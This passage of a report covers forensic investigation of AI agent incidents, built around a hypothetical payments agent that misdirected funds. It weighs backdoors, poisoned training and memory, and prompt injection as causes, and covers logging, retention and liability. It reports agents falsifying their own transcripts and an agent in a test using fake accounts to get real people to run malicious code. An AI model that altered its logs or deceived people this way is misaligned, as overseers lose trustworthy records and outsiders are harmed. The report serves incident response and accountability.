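Each of the first four answers is probably a but-for cause of the malicious release. AWS found that the code changed nothing in any customer's environment, so none of these causes led to a deletion. The incident provides no evidence of a fault in the model, because the agent never received the instruction. Nobody learned whether it would have obeyed or whether it had enough authority on users' computers to do much damage. Matsuoka treats the case as a serious near miss rather than an example of his full scenario.

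The cause an investigation settles on affects how widely a company looks for similar faults. AWS replaced the token and added protections to the build service. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (January 2026) disclosed a separate fault in four other repositories, where the filters meant to limit builds to trusted people were too loose. An investigation that blamed only the token's excessive scope would have had no reason to check those filters.

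### Recovering before the cause is known

The payments company may have to restart its agent before anyone knows whether the fault was in the model, the memory or an email. The safest first step is to stop the harm without altering the evidence. Matsuoka recommends revoking the agent's credentials, cutting off its outside connections, stopping it from synchronising with other agents and making shared storage read-only. He also recommends saving the logs and recording hashes of everything the agent uses before rebuilding anything.

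Each reset removes some possible causes and leaves others:

| What to reset | What this can remove | What may remain | What to save first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Poisoned training or a backdoor | False memories and hostile emails | The exact model, adapters and template files |
| Memory and document store | False facts and stored instructions | A backdoor, and the document that planted the memory | The store, its search index and its write logs |
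| Configuration | Altered prompts, plugins or approval rules | Faults in the weights or memory | The files and their change history |
| Credentials | Stolen or excessive access | Whatever made the agent propose the payment | Each credential's scope, expiry date and record of use |

If the cause is still unknown, the company should replace the credentials and restore the configuration from a trusted copy, since both take fairly little work. The agent can work without its saved memories for a while, though it may need the supplier records. Replacing the fine-tune takes more work, but the company can use the parent model in the meantime. These steps don't protect against another hostile email, so the company should also add a fixed check on new bank details before letting the agent make payments again.

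If the agent saved the false memory in May, restoring a backup from June will bring it back. A backup from April won't contain that memory, but it may contain old bank details for suppliers that have since moved. The agent could then pay the wrong account again. Matsuoka advises rebuilding memory from records whose source is known. He also warns that another agent may copy the bad entry back into the clean store.

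Removing only the bad memories is difficult. In the MemSecBench tests, Chen and colleagues asked each agent, in neutral terms, to clean up its memory. In 56.1% of the poisoned cases, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content and kept every memory they were supposed to keep. The choice of memory system changed this rate by up to 41 percentage points.

A memory's source seems to be a better guide than its wording to whether it is poisoned. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, reports a test of seven ways to clean a memory store containing 30 planted entries. The score combined how much poison a method removed, how much useful information it kept and how well it stopped the poison from coming back. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1, while a set of detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036.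 The test was small and used the proposal's own source labels, which many existing stores lack. Wiping the whole store scored zero, but a company that can easily rebuild its records might prefer to do that.

Resetting everything at once may stop the harm but leave the cause permanently unknown. If the company replaces the fine-tune, clears the memory and changes the system prompt on the same afternoon, correct payments the next day won't show which change mattered. The original components may also be gone. The company should keep an isolated copy of the old system, without working credentials, in which investigators can change one component at a time and then test combinations.

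The copy should include the state of the running programs as well as the files, because the saved states Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested didn't always replay faithfully without it. If the company shuts the agent down before anyone records that state, investigators may be unable to recover it.

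## Which records survive, who can obtain them and how much proof is needed

The payments company may know which replay would show what caused the harm but be unable to run it because another firm holds the model or a log has expired. How much this matters depends on what the company has to decide, since it needs far less evidence to suspend the agent than to win damages from the contractor.

### Who holds the records

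The last column of the table applies when the deployer, the company that puts the agent to use, can only send requests to a model that another firm hosts.

| Explanation | Records it depends on | Who usually holds them | Can the deployer test it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Training and feedback data, the source of each example, records of each training run | Model developer or fine-tuner | No |
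| Backdoored fine-tune | Weights, parent model, saved checkpoints, history of every change | Fine-tuner and the parent's developer | No, though it can look for odd behaviour |
| Prompt injection | The complete context, and the original email or web page | Deployer, and the model's host for a limited time | Mostly, while the host still offers the same version |
| Corrupted retrieval or memory | Dated copies of the store, write logs, the passages retrieved | Deployer, or whoever hosts the store | Yes, if it runs the store itself |
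| Tool-permission failure | Past settings, credentials, approvals, the tool's own log | Deployer and tool provider | Mostly, but only the bank can show which orders it received |
| No attacker | The user's request, the agent's reasoning, the model's change log | User, deployer and developer | Only in part |

Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Documentation and change logs mainly help identify system factors, such as training, and tool records help identify contextual factors. The model's reasoning, its actions, and the log's timestamps and identifiers are relevant to all three kinds of factor in their scheme. A company that can't keep everything should therefore prioritize these records and the text the agent read.

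They also want a separate log for every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first one's output. If the harness shortened a long email before the payments model read it, and removed a line saying the new account was only for refunds, the model's log would contain only the shortened version. The investigator would need the harness's log to see what was missing.

For tools, Ezell and colleagues recommend recording how the agent gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use. In the payments case, these records would preserve the supplier's old bank details, which the agent overwrote.

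Some of this information never reaches the developer or deployer, such as which accounts and permissions a user gave an agent and how they set up their browser. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to share such details voluntarily, as other software makers do when a program crashes.

A tool provider may also hold the best record of what the agent did to outsiders. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that an agent in one of its tests used fabricated accounts to fake independent support and messaged real people to get them to run malicious code. According to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*, a note for company lawyers, the code-sharing site GitHub suspended the agent's account and worked with AISI to remove what it had left behind. Removing such material protects other users, but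 somebody has to copy it first to preserve the evidence. Although AISI ran the test itself, it couldn't establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

### What a deployer cannot test alone

Suppose the contractor hosts the fine-tune, so the payments company has never had the model file. The company can still delete the suspicious email, restore an earlier document store or put back an old system prompt, and replay the payment after each change. It can also give the same context to other developers' models. If they all pay correctly and the contractor's model keeps paying the wrong account, the company has good reason to suspect the contractor's model.

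The company can't get much further by itself. Poisoned invoices, a deliberate backdoor and careless but honest training could all produce those results, and the records that would distinguish them are on the contractor's computers. The company may not even know whether it is testing the right model, because the contractor could have updated it since the payment. For this reason, Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact model and system version. Developers may also hold the model's written reasoning, which deployers never receive.

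For serious incidents, they propose that developers set up secure access programmes, in which investigators work with the model on the developer's premises or through a special interface. OpenAI gave METR roughly this kind of access after the Hugging Face attack. A company that has lost 48,000 euros has much less bargaining power, so it needs to have access written into its contract before anything goes wrong.

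The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, gives similar advice in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework calls for contracts that define each party's role in an incident, including the model provider's. It makes providers responsible for the robustness of the model and the security of the systems that run it, and customers responsible for controlling prompts and context and for detecting incidents. The customer would therefore usually notice the harm first, but the provider would hold the evidence for two of the main explanations, poisoned training data and a backdoored fine-tune. A useful contract would require the provider to keep each released version, its training data and the sources of that data for a fixed period, and to let an independent expert examine them.

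### What a useful log contains

Under CoSAI's framework, each log entry should include the time, the person or program that acted, the full prompt and response, the model's name and version, the documents retrieved, the tools called, and an identifier that connects related events across systems. The payments log had only the tool calls. If it had also included the prompt and the retrieved documents, an investigator could see whether the false account number was in an email, in the supplier's record or in neither.

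The connecting identifier matters most when the cause came long before the harm. If the agent saved a false memory in May and relied on it in July, an investigator could use the identifier to trace the July action back to the May conversation.

CoSAI also recommends keeping the model's raw output, because a replay can show how often the agent makes the wrong payment but not what it wrote during the incident.

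Logs from other systems can fill gaps in the agent's own. A database log, for example, would show whether an employee had edited the supplier's record directly. CoSAI also wants companies to track whether users' inputs later become training data. If the contractor collected the company's emails to train the next version, a hostile email that failed in May could become a poisoned training example by the autumn. Even a log with all these fields may omit the program's internal function calls, a gap that held up the GPT-Researcher investigation.

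### Retention and privacy

Many of these records don't last long. As of May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under the 30-day default, it would have deleted its copy of a conversation in May before a payment in July. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it.

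A deployer can keep its own record instead of depending on those copies. The payments company's harness assembles the context, so the company can save it before sending it to the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could do more damage, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. Under the EU's AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, which would have been long enough in this example.

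Storing records for longer increases the risk to privacy, because prompts and emails often contain personal or confidential information. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. Most respondents counted AI agents as insiders, and 46% said that privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring made insider incidents harder to detect, the most common barrier named. Trellix sells security products, so it has an interest in the finding that detection is difficult.

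Ezell and colleagues recommend redacted logs for ordinary incident reports and fuller ones for investigators. But if the company blacks out every account number, nobody can see that the number in the email matches the one in the payment order. Replacing each number with its own code, used wherever that number appears, would hide the account but preserve the match. A redacted context is still unsuitable for a replay, since the redacted words might have been the trigger.

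CoSAI advises companies to set retention goals when they design the system. The payments company could keep full contexts for a year for any run that changes bank details and delete the rest after a month. An investigator would then have most of the records they needed, and storage would cost much less. However, the conversation that planted a false memory might not have involved a change of bank details, in which case it would be deleted after a month.

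### Logs that an agent can change

A long retention period doesn't help if the agent can alter the log. An agent with command-line access may be able to edit or delete files on the computer where it runs, including its own logs. Tidwell's *How to set up your reasoning forensics black box* proposes sending logs to separate storage where entries can be added but not changed. The logs would stay encrypted, and investigators could open them only during a formal investigation or a regulatory audit.

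Write-once storage protects an entry only after it is stored. Some of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of their transcripts, and write-once storage would have preserved the false version. Software outside the agent's control should therefore record each tool call as it happens, so that the investigator doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) warns that evidence may also be written to mislead an AI system used in the investigation.

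### What companies disclose

Outsiders usually have to rely on what companies choose to publish. Manifold Security, a company that specialises in AI security, keeps a list of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the company's figures for the 59 incidents on the list as of 30 October 2026:

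| What Manifold measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Incidents whose root cause the disclosure fully explained | 24% |
| Incidents whose disclosure gave the exact model and version | 12% |
| Median time from the first harmful action to disclosure | 70 days |

These percentages correspond to about 14 and 7 incidents. At least half of the full explanations must therefore have lacked the exact model version, so an outsider couldn't rerun the same model to check them. The median delay is much longer than a 30-day retention period. If a victim first heard of an incident after 70 days, a log kept for 30 days would have expired 40 days earlier, unless somebody had already decided to keep it.

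One company made the count and decided what qualified as a "fully" disclosed cause. The count covers only incidents that became public. Companies may be more willing to disclose an incident when they understand its cause, or may disclose one only when a victim forces them to, so the figures can't be applied to incidents in general.

Ezell and colleagues point out that existing public databases depend on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include activity logs or details of the system. Developers have better information but little incentive to share findings that make them look bad, and uncertainty about liability can discourage them from writing those findings down.

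A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, has proposed that participating companies disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The framework was still a proposal in August 2026 and would bind only the companies that joined.

### Three levels of proof

The same evidence can be more than enough for one decision and far too little for another:

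| Decision | What the company has to establish | What would be enough in the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the incident | That the risk of more harm outweighs the cost of a pause | One payment that nobody can explain |
| Report a serious incident under the EU AI Act | Harm of a kind the Act covers, and at least a reasonable likelihood that the AI system caused it | Evidence that the agent made the payment, if the Act covered the loss |
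| Win damages in a US civil court | That a particular defendant's wrongful act more probably than not caused the loss | Evidence against the contractor or another named party |

To contain the incident, the company only has to compare risks. If $p$ is the probability of another wrong payment during a pause, $L$ the loss it would cause and $C$ the cost of pausing, then suspending the agent is worthwhile when

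$$p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

If a day without the agent costs 500 euros and another wrong payment would cost 48,000, the company should suspend the agent when the chance of such a payment that day exceeds about 1%. It can make that decision without knowing whether the cause was an email or a backdoor.

CoSAI's sample procedure for poisoned memory isolates the agent's session as soon as a memory looks suspicious, before analysts examine the entry to confirm an attack. Tidwell would suspend an agent's privileges automatically in certain situations, such as when it tries to process data planted as a decoy. Both approaches will sometimes stop an agent that hasn't been compromised, but this usually does little harm if a person can quickly restart it.

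The security chiefs in Trellix's survey estimated that they took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, Help Net Security reports. An agent could make hundreds of payments in that time.

Acting too quickly can destroy evidence needed for later decisions. CoSAI's framework lists resetting the memory and purging the conversation history among its containment measures for an agent with memory. If the agent acted on a false memory, those steps would erase the entry the investigator most needs. CoSAI also tells companies to make forensic copies before containment, including the state of the document store and the model weights, and to record who has handled each copy. Revoking the agent's credentials first, as Matsuoka recommends, gives the company time to make these copies.

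### Reporting to a regulator

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These are incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later, so it doesn't need to know which fault caused the harm before reporting.

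Under the same article, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the model as a precaution without informing them first could break that rule. Authorities that supervise high-risk systems can also demand documentation and training data that a deployer would struggle to obtain.

The payments company would probably not benefit from any of this. An agent that pays invoices doesn't obviously fit any of the Act's high-risk categories, and a loss of 48,000 euros may not qualify as serious harm to property. Since adopting the Act, lawmakers have also postponed its main duties for high-risk systems. Other laws might still apply. If the agent had leaked personal data instead, the company would normally have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation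 (GDPR).

Under separate rules, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Ezell and colleagues noted that the code's third draft required a "root cause analysis" but that the EU had not described how to do one or what information to use. The final code, published in July 2025, kept the requirement, which includes describing the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, such as the inputs and any safeguards that failed. Developers that sign the code also agree to keep the relevant records for at least five years.

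This is closer to what an investigator needs than a statement that the model malfunctioned. But the code doesn't require a replay test or a minimum number of runs, so two developers could do very different amounts of work and both call the result a root-cause analysis. The code probably wouldn't cover a small contractor. Ezell and colleagues add that the regulators who receive confidential reports may lack the expertise to analyse them in depth.

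### Winning damages

A claimant in a US civil case normally has to show that the defendant's wrongful act more probably than not caused the loss. Replay rates can help show this, because if the suspected cause more than doubles the rate of wrong payments, the estimated share of wrong payments that depends on it is more than half. Some US courts have used a similar doubling of risk in cases about drugs and chemicals. The hostile email raised the rate of wrong payments from 10% to 90%, so the estimated share is about 89%, well above half. The poisoned training raised the rate from 50% to 83%, which gives a share of only about 40%, too low to meet this test even if somebody poisoned the data on purpose. A court would also consider all the other evidence and how closely the replay matched the original conditions.

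German civil courts in principle require stronger proof. The judge must be personally convinced that the claim is true, with enough certainty to silence reasonable doubt but not necessarily to rule out every other possibility.

A lawsuit can also produce records that the claimant couldn't otherwise obtain. In US federal courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a party that expects a lawsuit must preserve its electronic records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. A provider that deleted its logs on the normal 30-day schedule, before anyone complained, would probably face no such penalty. The payments company should therefore write to the contractor at once and ask it to keep everything.

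If an agent harms a private person in the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive may make the claim much easier. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if it wasn't negligent. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for work. A person whose agent deleted their family photographs might have a claim. The payments company couldn't rely on the directive, because only natural persons can claim and it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as a misdirected payment.

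Such a claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive offers help at several points:

- If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same after an obvious malfunction in normal use.
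- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes whichever element the claimant cannot prove, provided that the claimant shows it is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. According to a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the directive), a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make causation hard to prove.

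The owner of the photographs would therefore often not need to identify which component failed. An agent that deletes an album when asked to rename it has obviously malfunctioned, whether the fault was in its weights or its memory. The manufacturer may still be liable if an attacker was involved, because the directive doesn't reduce its liability when a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage. If the manufacturer then tried to recover the money from its own suppliers, it would matter again whether the cause was poisoned data or a bad permission setting.

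### When several parties may be responsible

The payments company has to name a defendant, but it may not have enough evidence against any one party. Suppose the investigator puts the probability at 45% that the contractor planted a backdoor, 35% that an outsider's email misled a model with no backdoor, and 20% that the agent made a mistake without anyone tampering with it. No explanation reaches 50%, so the company could lose against everyone, even though there is an 80% chance that either the contractor or the outsider wronged it.

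Courts have faced this problem in other settings. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California made each hunter prove that he hadn't caused the injury, and since neither could, both were liable.

Germany has a similar rule in section 830 of its Civil Code. If several people each acted wrongfully in a way that could have caused the damage, and one of them must have caused it, each is liable when nobody can establish which one did. German courts don't normally apply the rule if the claimant alone may have caused the damage.

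Neither rule would help the company much on these probabilities. Both apply only if one of the wrongdoers caused the harm, and there is a real possibility that the agent made a mistake without anyone's wrongdoing. In Germany, the contractor could also argue that the company's own system prompt or outdated records had misled the agent. The investigator would have to exclude those explanations before the company could use either rule, and the evidence for that would again include the old system prompt, the document store and the exact model.

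The number of parties who could be responsible matters more to a court than the number of technical explanations. If one vendor had supplied the fine-tune, the memory system and the permission settings, the company might be able to hold that vendor responsible without establishing which of the three failed. If each had come from a different supplier, the company would need much better records to show which one was at fault.

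Courts do not appear to have applied either rule to an AI agent yet. Mondaq describes questions of authority, attribution and evidence as still emerging, and suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate claim when an agent breaks a platform's terms. It may also be the most immediate claim for the payments company. If its contract required the contractor to keep the training records and the contractor deleted them, the company can prove that breach without knowing what made the agent pay, but it would still have to show what it lost because the records were missing.
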